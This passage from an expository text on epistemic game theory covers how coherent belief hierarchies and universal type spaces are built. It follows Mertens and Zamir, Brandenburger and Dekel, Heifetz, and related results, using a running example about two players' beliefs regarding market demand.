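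We can call the last of these the *support condition*. It reflects the assumption that players know their own beliefs. If the modeller does not allow Ann to hold belief t in some situation, then when Ann holds t, she knows that she does and can rule that situation out.

A coherent beliefs hierarchy is a sequence of sets, so despite its name it isn't any player's belief hierarchy. Ann's hierarchy, for example, is a sequence of probability measures, one for each order. Each point of C_K contains a state of nature and every player's first K orders of belief. The set C_K lists the combinations that the modeller considers possible, without assigning them probabilities.

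It is tempting to picture these sets as a shrinking sequence, but C₁ is not a subset of C₀. If C₀ is {0, 1}, its members are numbers, while the members of C₁ are triples. To compare them we need a single space that contains every level. Mertens and Zamir use the infinite product X of S with the spaces of all possible beliefs, coherent or not, of every player at every order. Each Cₖ corresponds to a cylinder set Ĉₖ in X, which consists of all the infinite sequences whose coordinates up to order k form a point of Cₖ. (A measure on Cₖ₋₁ counts here as a measure on the larger space that gives everything outside Cₖ₋₁ probability zero.) The cylinders really are nested:

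Ĉ₀ ⊇ Ĉ₁ ⊇ Ĉ₂ ⊇ …

Each level keeps the conditions on the lower orders and adds conditions on one more order. By the first condition in the list, Ĉₖ and Ĉₖ₋₁ have the same projection onto the coordinates up to order k − 1, so the cylinders shrink only in the new coordinates.

### An interval that works and a rule that fails

Let S = {0, 1} as before, with 1 for high demand, and suppose that both players may have any first-order probability between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever demand is. Then C₀ = {0, 1} and

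C₁ = {0, 1} × [0.6, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.8],

which we can draw as two squares, one for each level of demand. Both states of nature extend to points of C₁. The support condition holds too. Ann's belief 0.7, for example, occurs together with both states, and it certainly gives the set {0, 1} probability 1.

Ann's second-order belief is a measure on the two squares. If her first-order belief is 0.7, she is certain of it, so the measure is confined to the two line segments where q₁ = 0.7, one in each square. Coherence fixes the total weight on each segment, 0.7 for high demand and 0.3 for low. She can distribute the weight along the segments in any way, but they run only from 0.6 to 0.8, because the measure is on C₁. So Ann is certain that Bob's probability lies in that interval. At the third order, she is certain that Bob is certain that her probability lies there too, and so on. The definition therefore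 makes the modeller's restriction on first-order beliefs commonly certain.

Now suppose the modeller wants Ann to be reasonably well informed, and allows her the belief 0.7 only when demand is high and the belief 0.2 only when demand is low. Bob may still have any belief in [0.6, 0.8]. The set C₁ then consists of the triples (1, 0.7, q₂) and (0, 0.2, q₂), and it fails the support condition. The belief 0.7 occurs only with state 1 but assigns probability 0.3 to state 0. Similarly, the belief 0.2 occurs only with state 0 but assigns probability 0.2 to state 1. If Ann knew the modeller's rule, she could infer the level of demand from her own belief, and she would then be certain of it and no longer hold the belief she started with.

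The repair is to allow each of Ann's beliefs in both states, which gives

C₁ = {0, 1} × {0.2, 0.7} × [0.6, 0.8].

This set, C₁, satisfies all the conditions, but it shows only which combinations of belief and state are possible. To express the idea that Ann tends to be right, one has to put probabilities on the set, because that idea concerns how often each belief goes with each state. Suppose, for instance, that Ann's two beliefs are equally frequent, and that demand is high in 70 per cent of the cases in which she believes 0.7 and in 20 per cent of those in which she believes 0.2. Then the level she thinks likelier is the true one three times out of four.

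A modeller can tie a belief to a state if the belief is a certainty. Ann may assign probability 1 to high demand only when demand is high, and probability 0 only when it is low, in which case she knows the level of demand. She may also assign probability 1 only when demand is high, but probability 0.2 in either state, as she would if she sometimes received good news and never received bad news.

### The universal belief space

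The most permissive case requires only coherence and each player's certainty about his or her own beliefs. Let Y₀ = S, which Mertens and Zamir assume to be compact. For each k ≥ 1, let Yₖ be the set of points in Yₖ₋₁ × [Δ(Yₖ₋₁)]ⁿ that satisfy two conditions for every player when k ≥ 2: the new belief's marginal on Yₖ₋₂ equals the player's previous belief, and the new belief assigns probability 1 to the player having that previous belief. With two players and S = {0, 1}, Y₁ consists of two full unit squares, one for each state.

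The *universal belief space* Y is the *projective limit* of the sets Yₖ. Its members are the infinite sequences (y₀, y₁, y₂, …) in which each yₖ belongs to Yₖ and is the projection of yₖ₊₁. Equivalently, Y is the intersection of all the cylinders Ŷₖ in the product X. Each member of Y is a state of the world, which consists of a state of nature and, for each player, a complete coherent hierarchy of beliefs.

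Mertens and Zamir prove in their Proposition 2.10 that every point of Yₖ extends to a point of Yₖ₊₁, and hence, one order after another, to a point of Y. This needs proof because a shrinking sequence of sets can lose points on the way to its limit. For example, a first-order belief might have extended to sixteen orders but not to seventeen.

The proof relies on their Lemma 2.12. Suppose D is a compact subset of a product A × B of compact sets, and q is a probability measure on A. Let D_A be the projection of D onto A, the set of all a that occur in some pair in D. Then there is a probability measure p on D whose marginal on A is q exactly when q(D_A) = 1. The condition is necessary because a measure on D can't give any weight to an a that occurs in no pair. It is also easy to see that the condition is sufficient when q puts all its weight on finitely many points. For each point a with positive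 weight, we can choose some b for which (a, b) is in D and put all of a's weight on that pair.

For a general q there may be uncountably many choices, which Mertens and Zamir avoid making. The measure q determines the average of every continuous function on D that depends only on a. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, this rule for averaging extends to all continuous functions on D in a way that gives every nonnegative function a nonnegative average. The Riesz representation theorem then turns the extended rule into a measure p. This proves that p exists but doesn't give a formula for it.

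To apply the lemma, we take a point y of Yₖ and look for a belief of order k + 1 for Ann. Coherence fixes its marginal on the lower orders, and her certainty about herself fixes its marginal on her own order-k belief. By the lemma, the new belief exists if every lower-order situation ỹ that she considers possible can occur together with her actual order-k belief at some point of Yₖ. By the previous step of the induction, ỹ extends to some point of Yₖ. That point may give Ann a different order-k belief, so we replace it with the one she has at y. Bob's part still satisfies its conditions because these don't involve Ann's order-k belief. Ann's part satisfies hers because it did so at y, and her beliefs up to order k − 1 are the same in ỹ as in y, since she is certain of them.

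Heifetz, in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, instead constructs an extension explicitly, using a default state, say high demand. To extend Ann's first-order belief 0.7, we suppose she is certain that Bob is certain of high demand. Her second-order belief then puts 0.7 on the pair (1, 1) and 0.3 on (0, 1). For the next order, we suppose she is also certain that Bob, whatever he believes about demand, is certain that she is certain it is high. Continuing like this gives her a belief at every order. The method needs a default belief that is available everywhere. If Bob's probability had to lie in [0.6, 0.8], certainty of high demand wouldn't be available, but 0.7 could be the default instead. If the beliefs available to Bob varied with the state, there might be no suitable default, but the lemma would still apply.

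### From sequences to types

The first section left open whether a coherent hierarchy amounts to a single probability measure. When S is compact, it does. At a given state of the world, Ann's belief of order k determines the average of every continuous function that depends only on the levels below k. By coherence, her higher-order beliefs give the same averages. Every continuous function on Y is a limit of functions that depend on finitely many levels, so all the averages are fixed, and exactly one measure on Y has them. This measure is Ann's type. The possible types form the same space T for every player, and Mertens and Zamir show that

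Y = S × Tⁿ and T = Δ(S × Tⁿ⁻¹).

The equals signs denote one-to-one correspondences that are continuous in both directions. According to the first equation, any state of nature can occur with any combination of types. For example, Ann may be certain that Bob has a particular type when he has a different one. The second equation is Harsanyi's description of a type. Unfolding a measure on S × Tⁿ⁻¹ and adding the player's certainty about his or her own lower-order beliefs gives back the hierarchy.

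The second equation also implies that the construction needs no layers beyond the infinite hierarchy. Ann does not know Bob's infinite hierarchy, so she has a belief about it. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, point out that adding this belief as a further layer would be redundant, because Ann's own hierarchy already determines it.

Böge and Eisele proved a theorem of this kind before Mertens and Zamir. Their 1979 paper, *On solutions of Bayesian games*, gives what they call a "direct access to the system of complete reflections", and Armbruster and Böge published a similar construction the same year. Tan and Werlang credit the basic result to all three papers. Both earlier papers included the players' strategy choices in the basic uncertainty because they were about solving games. In Mertens and Zamir's paper, a state of nature specifies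 the game itself, meaning the available strategies and the payoffs.

Mertens and Zamir argue that requiring S to be compact is not very restrictive. If the set of basic parameters and each player's set of actions are compact, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then the set of all combinations of a parameter and a list of utility functions is also compact. A modeller can therefore leave the players' payoffs unspecified. If S is finite or countable, topology plays no real role, because the events are those generated by statements of the form "gives E probability at least p".

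Heifetz gives an example in which compactness is less natural. The unknown parameter is a number in [0, 1], and before the game begins the players learn from a public signal which subset it lies in. They might learn that the number is rational, and the rational numbers in [0, 1] don't form a compact set. He extended the construction to every Hausdorff space, where any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. His beliefs must be *regular* measures, which means that every event has compact subsets with probability arbitrarily close to its own. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Heifetz and Samet later found coherent hierarchies on a general measurable space that don't correspond to any type.

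### Coherence removes nothing, certainty can

Coherence and certainty both restrict higher-order beliefs, but they affect the lower orders differently. Coherence strongly restricts second-order beliefs, yet it allows every first-order belief (Proposition 2.10).

Suppose we instead require Ann to be certain of some event E about demand and Bob's belief. By Lemma 2.12, when E is compact, she can hold a first-order belief exactly when it gives probability 1 to the set of demand levels that occur in E. If E is "Bob is certain that demand is high", both demand levels occur in E, so no first-order belief is ruled out. Ann can give high demand a probability of only 0.3 and still be certain that Bob is certain of it. If E is "demand is high and Bob is certain of it", low demand doesn't occur in E, so Ann must give high demand probability 1.

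When a restriction is commonly certain, one removal can lead to others. Suppose Ann must assign high demand probability 1 when demand is high and 0.2 when it is low, while Bob can have any belief. Assume that this rule holds and that this is commonly certain. If Ann assigned 0.2, she would infer from the rule that demand was low and assign 0 instead, so she can't assign 0.2. The rule allows her no other belief when demand is low, so low demand is impossible. Bob is certain of all this, so he must be certain of high demand, although the rule doesn't restrict his beliefs. Only the triple (1, 1, 1) survives. If the rule had 0.7 in place of 1, no triple would survive.

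A coherent beliefs hierarchy is a description in which these removals are already complete. The modeller may exclude any beliefs, provided that each remaining belief gives probability 1 to situations in which the player could still hold that belief. One concern is that this check covers only finitely many orders, while common certainty involves all of them.

### Belief-closed sets

A closed subset C of Y is *belief-closed* if, at every state of the world in C, every player gives C probability 1. In the terms used for the email game, C is 1-evident, so it is commonly certain at each of its states. In *The Belief Space*, Sorin and Zamir (2015) call these sets belief subspaces and describe them as closely related to common knowledge. The whole of Y is belief-closed. A much smaller example has two states of the world, one with high demand and one with low. In both states, each player gives high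 demand probability 0.7, and this is commonly certain.

Requiring the set to be closed excludes some familiar type spaces. For example, the states of the email game don't form a closed subset of Y, because they approach a limit that isn't among them, the state at which θ₁ is commonly certain. Adding this one state makes the set belief-closed, because both players are certain of that state when it occurs.

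Mertens and Zamir's Property 6 addresses the concern about finitely many orders. For every coherent beliefs hierarchy C₀, …, C_K, there is a belief-closed set whose projection onto each level k ≤ K is exactly Cₖ. The set therefore keeps every belief that the modeller allowed at the first K orders and adds no others at those orders. The support condition and Lemma 2.12 imply that every belief of order K in C_K extends to a measure on C_K. All the possible extensions for all the players form the next set, which again satisfies the conditions, so the step can be repeated. The belief-closed set is the projective limit of the resulting sequence.

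For the interval example, the result is the set of all states of the world at which both players' probabilities lie in [0.6, 0.8] and this is commonly certain. Every combination in C₁ occurs at some state in the set. For example, there are many states at which demand is low, Ann's probability is 0.63 and Bob's is 0.78, because the players' higher-order beliefs can vary. The construction uses every possible extension, so it produces the largest belief-closed set that fits the description.

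Smaller sets can fit the same description. Suppose each player's type is the probability in [0.6, 0.8] that the player gives to high demand, and each player treats the other's type as independent of demand and equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. The possible first-order beliefs are the same as before, but Ann's second-order belief now depends only on her first-order one. She can no longer suspect, for instance, that Bob's type is higher when demand is high. As in any small type space, the players are commonly certain of these extra assumptions.

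The same construction covers players who know something about their own situation. Suppose a state of nature specifies both the level of demand and whether Bob's costs are high or low, so that S has four members. Bob knows his costs and Ann may not. At each state of nature, C₁ allows Bob any belief that gives probability 1 to his actual costs, and allows Ann any belief. If Bob is certain that his costs are low, his belief occurs at exactly the two states in which they are low, and it gives those states probability 1. The support condition therefore holds, and Property 6 gives a belief-closed set in which Bob knows his costs, Ann is certain that he does, Bob is certain that she is certain, and so on. Mertens and Zamir give the general version in Remark 2.17, where a function hᵢ on S specifies what player i observes at each state of nature. They have in mind players who know their own utility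 functions.

Mertens and Zamir also show that each player can tell from his or her own type alone whether everyone's beliefs come from a common prior. If they do, the player can work out the prior and which states of the world it covers, and assigns probability zero to being wrong.

### Types that differ only in name

Harsanyi's type spaces contain far fewer types than T and label them arbitrarily. To relate these spaces to Y, Mertens and Zamir define an abstract belief space as a compact set of states of the world with two kinds of continuous map. One map assigns each state of the world a state of nature. The others, one for each player, assign each state of the world a probability measure over the whole set. Each player must be certain of their own measure. Unfolding the beliefs at each state gives a point of Y, and these points form a belief-closed set.

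Unfolding merges states that differ only in redundant types, and types can be redundant even when their measures differ. Suppose Ann has types a and a′, Bob has types b and b′, and all four types assign probability 0.7 to high demand. When Ann's type is a, she is certain that Bob's is b, and when hers is a′, she is certain that his is b′. When Bob's type is b, he is certain that Ann's is a, and when his is b′, he is certain that hers is a′. With two levels of demand, this makes eight states. But Ann has the same hierarchy at all eight, and so does Bob, because each always assigns probability 0.7 to high demand, is certain that the other does, and so on. Unfolding therefore maps the eight states to two points of Y, one for each level of demand.

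Mertens and Zamir call a space *non-redundant* if this kind of merging can't occur. Their definition uses the smallest sigma-algebra that contains every event about the state of nature and, for each event in it, every event of the form "this player gives that event probability at least p". The space is non-redundant if, for any two of its states, some event in this sigma-algebra contains one but not the other. In the example, every type gives high demand the same probability, so the sigma-algebra contains only the four events about demand, and none of them distinguishes a from a′.

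When a space is non-redundant, unfolding is one-to-one, so the space is the same as a belief-closed subset of Y apart from the names of its points. In this sense, Y contains every type space on S, at least among those that are compact and continuous. Mertens and Zamir also prove that any other compact spaces that satisfy the two equations for Y and T can be mapped continuously onto theirs. Other solutions may be larger, but they can't contain a hierarchy that Y lacks.

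### Approximation by finite models

Most work on games with incomplete information assumes finitely many states of the world, but Y and most of its belief-closed subsets are infinite even when S has only two members. Mertens and Zamir offer "some justification" for the finite assumption in their Theorem 3.1. For any belief-closed set C and any finite cover of Y by open sets, there is a finite belief-closed set C* such that every state in C shares one of the open sets with some state in C*, and every state in C* shares one with some state in C. If we think of the cover as the resolution at which an observer can tell states of the world apart, the observer can't distinguish C from C*.

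The proof divides the space of types into finitely many small cells and chooses one representative of each, from C where possible. It then turns each representative's measure into a measure on the finite set of representatives by moving all the weight the measure gives to a cell onto that cell's representative.

We can approximate the type space with independent beliefs in [0.6, 0.8] by keeping only the types 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Type 0.6 replaces the numbers up to 0.65, type 0.7 those from 0.65 to 0.75, and type 0.8 those above 0.75. In the original space, Ann considers all of Bob's numbers equally likely, so she now gives his three types probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Her own probability for high demand changes by at most 0.05, and her expectation of Bob's number stays at 0.7. With a finer grid, the differences at any given order become as small as one likes.

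Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what the modeller wants to preserve. Two measures count as close here if they give nearly the same averages for finitely many continuous functions, even if one gives an event probability zero and the other gives it probability one. In the original space, Ann gives probability zero to Bob's number being exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In the finite version, she is certain that it is one of the three, Bob is certain that she is certain, and the fact is commonly certain. However fine the grid, some statement of this kind is commonly certain in the finite model, while both players in the original model are certain that it is false.

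## Brandenburger and Dekel's construction: cutting down the space of all hierarchies

Mertens and Zamir require coherence at every level, so an incoherent belief never enters their sets. Brandenburger and Dekel (2023), in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, a reprint of their 1993 paper, instead start with every sequence of beliefs and remove those that contradict themselves. They then remove every sequence in which a player isn't certain that the other player's beliefs are coherent, and so on. The construction relies mainly on one standard theorem of probability theory, and it shows that hierarchies become types when coherence is common knowledge among the players.

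### Every sequence of beliefs

We take two players and keep the spaces X₀ = S and Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁) from the first section. Let

T₀ = Δ(X₀) × Δ(X₁) × Δ(X₂) × …

A member of T₀ is a sequence (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …), where δₖ, the belief of order k, is a measure on Xₖ₋₁. The definition allows these beliefs to contradict one another.

The spaces Xₖ also allow the other player's beliefs to be incoherent. A point of X₂ consists of a level of demand and Bob's first- and second-order beliefs, which may disagree with each other. Ann's third-order belief is a measure on X₂, so the third order is the lowest at which she can doubt that Bob is coherent.

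Unlike Mertens and Zamir, Brandenburger and Dekel leave out Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs. De Vito (2023) also leaves them out in *Complete conditional type structures* and considers this harmless, because adding the players' certainty about themselves would not substantially change the results.

### Removing what fails

Let T₁ be the set of coherent sequences. Let T₂ be the set of sequences in T₁ whose owner is certain that the other player's sequence is in T₁. In general, Tₖ₊₁ contains the sequences in T₁ whose owner is certain that the other player's is in Tₖ. The sets shrink,

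T₀ ⊇ T₁ ⊇ T₂ ⊇ …,

and T* is the intersection of them all. It contains the hierarchies that satisfy common certainty of coherence.

To construct a sequence that is in T₁ but not in T₂, start with the sequence β of a player who gives high demand probability 0.5, is certain that the other player does too, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Its second-order belief c puts 0.5 on (1, 0.5) and 0.5 on (0, 0.5). Let β′ be the same sequence with c replaced by a belief d, which puts 0.6 on (1, 0.5) and 0.4 on (0, 0.5). The sequence β′ is incoherent because it gives high demand probability 0.5 at the first order and 0.6 at the second.

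Suppose Ann thinks high and low demand are equally likely and, whatever demand is, assigns probability 0.9 to Bob having the sequence β and 0.1 to him having β′. Her first three orders of belief are as follows.

| Order | Ann's belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 0.5; 0 with 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) with 0.5; (0, 0.5) with 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5, c) with 0.45; (0, 0.5, c) with 0.45; (1, 0.5, d) with 0.05; (0, 0.5, d) with 0.05 |

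Deleting the last entry of each triple in the third row merges the four points into two, each with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, giving the second row. Deleting Bob's number from the second row gives the first. The higher orders fit together in the same way, so Ann's hierarchy, which we call α, is in T₁. It isn't in T₂, because she assigns a probability of only 0.9 to Bob being coherent.

Ann's beliefs contain no contradiction, but she may be unable to act on them. Suppose Bob enters the market only if he gives high demand a probability above 0.55. If he has the sequence β′, his second-order belief implies that he should enter and his first-order belief implies that he should stay out, so Ann can't tell whether to expect a competitor. Lowering the 0.1 to one in a million would make this matter less to her, but α would still be outside T₂, which requires certainty.

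If Bob is coherent and certain that Ann has the hierarchy α, he is certain that she is coherent, so his hierarchy is in T₂. It isn't in T₃, because α isn't in T₂. If Ann is coherent and certain that Bob has this hierarchy, hers is in T₃ but not in T₄, and so on. Every step therefore removes some hierarchies, as every order of certainty did in the email game. The flaw first appears in the third-order belief in α, in the fourth-order belief in Bob's hierarchy, and in the fifth-order belief in Ann's new one.

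### From a coherent sequence to one measure

The definition of T₂ asks whether Ann is certain of something about Bob's whole sequence. None of her beliefs δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … covers the whole of it, so we need a single measure that does. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, obtains it from Kolmogorov's extension theorem. Consider the product

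S × T₀ = S × Δ(X₀) × Δ(X₁) × Δ(X₂) × …

The first factor of the product is X₀, the first two factors form X₁, the first three form X₂, and so on. Ann's belief δₖ is a measure on the first k factors, and coherence means that these measures agree on the factors they share. If they do, then by Kolmogorov's theorem exactly one measure on the whole product has δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … as its marginals. We write f(t) for this measure, where t is Ann's hierarchy. It is a belief about demand and Bob's entire sequence of beliefs.

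Because T₀ includes the incoherent sequences, any combination of coordinates can occur in S × T₀. This makes it a full product, so the standard version of the theorem applies.

Most of the theorem's proof is devoted to countable additivity. The probability of a cylinder set such as "demand is high and Bob's first-order belief is at least 0.6" comes from δ₂, and by coherence δ₃ and all later beliefs assign it the same probability. Finite additivity is easy to check. Countable additivity could fail if some shrinking sequence of cylinder sets had an empty intersection while all their probabilities stayed above a positive number ε.

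Compact sets rule this out. Each cylinder set contains a slightly smaller one whose finite-order condition defines a compact set, and we can choose these smaller sets so that the total probability lost is less than ε/2. The intersection of any finite number of the smaller sets then has positive probability, so it is nonempty. By compactness, all of the smaller sets have a point in common.

Conversely, any measure on S × T₀ has a marginal on each Xₖ, and these marginals form a coherent sequence, so the map f is a one-to-one correspondence between T₁ and Δ(S × T₀). It is also a *homeomorphism*, meaning it is continuous in both directions. Heifetz proves continuity using the fact that every open subset of the product is the union of a growing sequence of open cylinder sets. For any measure, one of these cylinder sets has nearly all of the open set's probability, and it depends on only finitely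 many orders of belief. Two hierarchies whose beliefs are nearly equal up to a high enough order therefore correspond to measures that are close.

### Closing the model

The correspondence between T₁ and Δ(S × T₀) doesn't yet give us Harsanyi's types, because in a type space a type's measure must cover only S and the other player's types. Ann's hierarchy is in T₁, but her measure covers all of Bob's sequences in T₀, including incoherent ones such as β′, which correspond to no measure.

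Common certainty of coherence removes the mismatch, because a coherent hierarchy t is in T* exactly when f(t) gives S × T* probability 1. Suppose t is in T*. Then t is in every Tₖ₊₁, so f(t) gives S × Tₖ probability 1 for every k. By countable additivity, f(t) also gives probability 1 to their intersection, S × T*. Conversely, suppose f(t) gives S × T* probability 1. Each S × Tₖ contains S × T*, so it also has probability 1. Hence t is in every Tₖ₊₁, and therefore in T*.

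The members of T* therefore correspond to the measures on S × T₀ that give all their probability to S × T*, and such a measure is in effect a measure on S × T*. This gives a homeomorphism

g: T* → Δ(S × T*).

Each hierarchy in T* is now a type in Harsanyi's sense, a measure over the state of nature and the other player's types. No more hierarchies need to be removed, because a player in T* is certain that the other player is also in T*. When S is a compact metric space, T* is equivalent to the set of types in Mertens and Zamir's universal belief space.

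The argument assumes that T₁, T₂ and the later sets are events, because Ann can assign probabilities only to events. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* notes that all of them are closed. Taking marginals is continuous, so a limit of coherent sequences is coherent, and T₁ is therefore closed. If a sequence of measures converges and each gives the same closed set probability 1, the limit does too, so T₂ and the later sets are also closed.

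The same two steps work for other kinds of belief. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* applies them to games with a population of players, in which each player has beliefs about how hierarchies are distributed in the population. It starts with types that may be incoherent, then requires them to be coherent, to be certain that the population contains only coherent types, and so on. In *Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs*, Ahn replaces the single belief at each order with a compact set of beliefs and finds that common knowledge of coherence again closes the model.

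### Which spaces the proof needs

Brandenburger and Dekel assume that S is a *Polish space*, a complete and separable metric space. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. It is separable if it has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line is Polish but not compact, so an unknown payoff may now be any real number.

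The proof of Kolmogorov's theorem uses the assumption that the spaces are Polish when it replaces sets with slightly smaller compact ones. This is always possible on a Polish space because every probability measure there is regular, meaning that compact subsets approximate every event. We need to assume only that S is Polish, because Δ(Z) is Polish whenever Z is, and so are finite and countable products of Polish spaces. All the Xₖ and T₀ are therefore Polish. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* notes that Δ(Z) is compact exactly when Z is, so T₀ is compact exactly when S is.

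Requiring a Polish space still excludes Heifetz's example of a number known only to be rational, because the rational numbers in [0, 1] don't form a Polish space. Heifetz allows this space and any other Hausdorff space because he requires every belief to be regular, which supplies the compact approximations directly. He uses Métivier's generalization of Kolmogorov's theorem, by which a coherent sequence of regular measures determines exactly one regular measure on the limit space.

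The assumption must also hold at each successive order of beliefs. Heifetz's main mathematical result is that if X is a Hausdorff space, so is the space of regular measures on X, for a suitable definition of closeness between measures. On a Polish space, his notion of closeness is the usual one and every measure is regular, so he gets the same types as Brandenburger and Dekel. He doubts that the construction extends to non-regular measures, citing Andersen and Jessen's 1948 counterexample to the extension theorem. He found it surprising that a result about measures depends so heavily on topology.

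Polish spaces cause a different difficulty in games with several moves, where Ann needs a belief for each situation she may observe, including those she originally gave probability zero. In De Vito's framework, she has a probability measure for each of countably many conditions, and the measures must agree with the usual rule for conditional probabilities wherever that rule applies. The space of all such systems of beliefs on a Polish space may not be Polish, so the spaces at higher orders might not be either. De Vito therefore uses the larger class of *Souslin spaces*, which are metrizable continuous images of Polish spaces, because the space of belief systems on a Souslin space is also Souslin. Coherence must hold under each condition separately. Hierarchies of conditional beliefs then correspond, as before, to conditional beliefs about S and the other player's hierarchies.

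### Coherence at each level, or one order at a time

Heifetz and De Vito both require coherence from the start, so common certainty of coherence holds automatically. In Heifetz's version, Ann's third-order belief is a measure over states of nature and *coherent* pairs of Bob's first- and second-order beliefs. The pair (0.5, d) isn't among them, so Ann can't give it probability 0.1, and we can't write down her hierarchy α.

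These restricted sets are no longer full products, so Heifetz needs the version of the extension theorem for projective limits, while Brandenburger and Dekel can use the standard one. Heifetz also uses the default state described earlier to prove that every coherent list of beliefs extends to the next order. He remarks that the construction doesn't strictly need this proof, and Brandenburger and Dekel don't use it.

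Brandenburger and Dekel's version has the advantage of making common certainty of coherence an explicit assumption about what players believe. The same assumption is built into Heifetz's rules, but it is easy to overlook there because his spaces exclude any player who violates it. A modeller can use T₁ to study players who doubt one another's coherence.

Checking whether a hierarchy belongs to T* seems harder in Brandenburger and Dekel's version, because the sets T₂, T₃ and so on depend on the measure f(t) over infinite sequences. In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Stuart Zoble proves a lemma that makes this measure unnecessary. A third-order belief is *hereditarily coherent* if it assigns probability 1 to the other player's first- and second-order beliefs agreeing. A belief of order four or more is hereditarily coherent if it assigns probability 1 to the other player's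 lower-order beliefs agreeing with one another and to those of order three or more being hereditarily coherent themselves. First- and second-order beliefs need no check, because they concern at most the other player's first-order belief, and there is no lower-order belief for it to agree with. According to the lemma, a coherent hierarchy is in T* exactly when all its beliefs of order three or more are hereditarily coherent.

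The proof uses cylinder sets. Bob is coherent if each of his beliefs from the second order up agrees with the one before it. There are countably many such conditions, and each involves only finitely many orders, so one of Ann's beliefs δₖ assigns it a probability. By countable additivity, Ann is certain that Bob is coherent exactly when she is certain of each condition. This determines which hierarchies belong to T₂, which Oyama's slides also describe order by order, and repeating the argument does the same for T₃, T₄ and all later sets.

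For Ann's hierarchy α, the check fails at the third order, where the triples in which Bob's beliefs agree have a probability of only 0.9 in the table. A modeller can therefore reject α without looking at Ann's fourth-order belief. A hierarchy that passes the check up to the tenth order may still fail at the eleventh, so no finite number of checks establishes that a given hierarchy is in T*. But someone constructing a hierarchy can add one belief at a time and check only the new one. Zoble uses this method to build hierarchies for players who choose rationalizable strategies.

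The lemma also implies that when S is Polish, Heifetz's coherent lists up to order k are exactly the coherent lists of hereditarily coherent beliefs, so his construction and Brandenburger and Dekel's produce the same hierarchies.

### Every type space maps into T*

In any type space with a Polish set of types for each player and a continuous map from types to measures, unfolding a type gives a hierarchy that satisfies common certainty of coherence, as the first section showed. Every such hierarchy belongs to T*.

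The unfolded hierarchies preserve the types' beliefs. In the first section's example, Bob of type b gave probability 0.5 to high demand with Ann of type a′, and 0.5 to low demand with Ann of type a. The map g assigns to b's hierarchy a measure that gives probability 0.5 to high demand with the hierarchy of a′, and 0.5 to low demand with the hierarchy of a. At every state made up of unfolded hierarchies, each player is certain that the other's hierarchy is also an unfolded one, so these hierarchies form a belief-closed part of the larger space.

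Oyama calls this an embedding, although it merges redundant types, as unfolding into Mertens and Zamir's space does. His slides end with the email game, whose types form a Polish space on which every map is continuous. The result therefore applies to the game without adding the limiting state that Mertens and Zamir's definition required.

For every measure on S × T* there is a type in T* that holds it. Game theorists call a type space with this property *complete*. De Vito credits Friedenberg and Keisler with showing that a complete type space can lack some hierarchies. Extending a theorem of Friedenberg's, De Vito proves, for both ordinary and conditional beliefs, that a complete type space contains every hierarchy if its sets of types are compact and its belief maps continuous. If the sets of types are only Souslin, it still contains every hierarchy up to any finite order. Without compactness,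 then, a modeller who wants all hierarchies can't rely on just any solution to the equation T = Δ(S × T). T* avoids this problem because its members are the hierarchies themselves.

### Is the information structure common knowledge?

Aumann's (1976) definition of common knowledge describes each player's information by a partition of the states of the world into cells. A player learns which cell contains the true state, and knows an event if the event contains that whole cell. To find the states where Ann knows that Bob knows that demand is high, we apply this rule with Bob's partition and then with Ann's. The result describes what Ann knows about Bob only if she knows his partition. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, point out that we can't use the definition to say that she knows it, because common knowledge is defined for events and a partition isn't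 an event in the state space. Theorists therefore assume informally that the information structure is common knowledge. When players hold probabilistic beliefs, this assumption has to cover both the priors and how each player's beliefs depend on his or her information.

Aumann replied that if the players are unsure about the structure, the states leave something out and the modeller should expand them. Brandenburger and Dekel do this with the space S × T* × T*, in which each state contains a state of nature and a complete hierarchy for each player. If Ann is unsure what Bob would believe in some situation, she is unsure which member of T* describes him, and her own hierarchy already includes her beliefs about that. The only other part of the structure is the map g, which assigns each hierarchy its measure. This map is a mathematical result and is the same in every state, so there is nothing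 about it for Ann to be uncertain of. In this sense, assuming that the information structure is common knowledge loses no generality, provided that the players satisfy common certainty of coherence.

This answer needs a definition of common knowledge that works on very large spaces, because T* is uncountable even when S has only two members. Any probability measure gives probability zero to all but countably many single states, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a player should believe after learning something that had probability zero. Suppose there are three states, the third has prior probability zero, and both players learn it when the third occurs. If they ignored this information and kept their prior, they would give the third state probability zero even when it occurred. The third state would then be common knowledge according to their partitions, but neither player would know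 it according to their beliefs. The 1987 paper rules this out by requiring each player to give probability 1 to whatever he or she has learned. This requirement holds automatically on the expanded space if S is Polish.

The result concerns the whole of T*, so it doesn't justify the extra assumptions built into a small type space. But the larger space lets us state those assumptions formally, because the small type space corresponds to an event in it.

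In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul accept that there are good reasons to assume a commonly known model, but point out that these reasons don't give the players a prior over its states. The map g specifies what Ann believes when she has a particular hierarchy, but not how likely she thought she was to have that hierarchy before she learned anything, or whether there was such an earlier stage. Dekel and Gul therefore question concepts that depend on a prior, including the common prior assumption and ex ante efficiency, which judges outcomes by the payoffs players expected before receiving any information.

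## Heifetz and Samet's counterexample: coherent hierarchies that are not types

Mertens and Zamir, Brandenburger and Dekel, and Heifetz all assume a topology on S, which specifies when states of nature are close to one another. Belief hierarchies can be defined without a topology because the definition uses only events. If S is just a *measurable space*, meaning a set with a sigma-algebra, we can still write down beliefs of every order, check whether they are coherent, define type spaces and unfold their types. However, Heifetz and Samet (1999) proved in *Coherent beliefs are not always types* that some coherent hierarchies in this setting belong to no type in any type space.

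### What coherence guarantees

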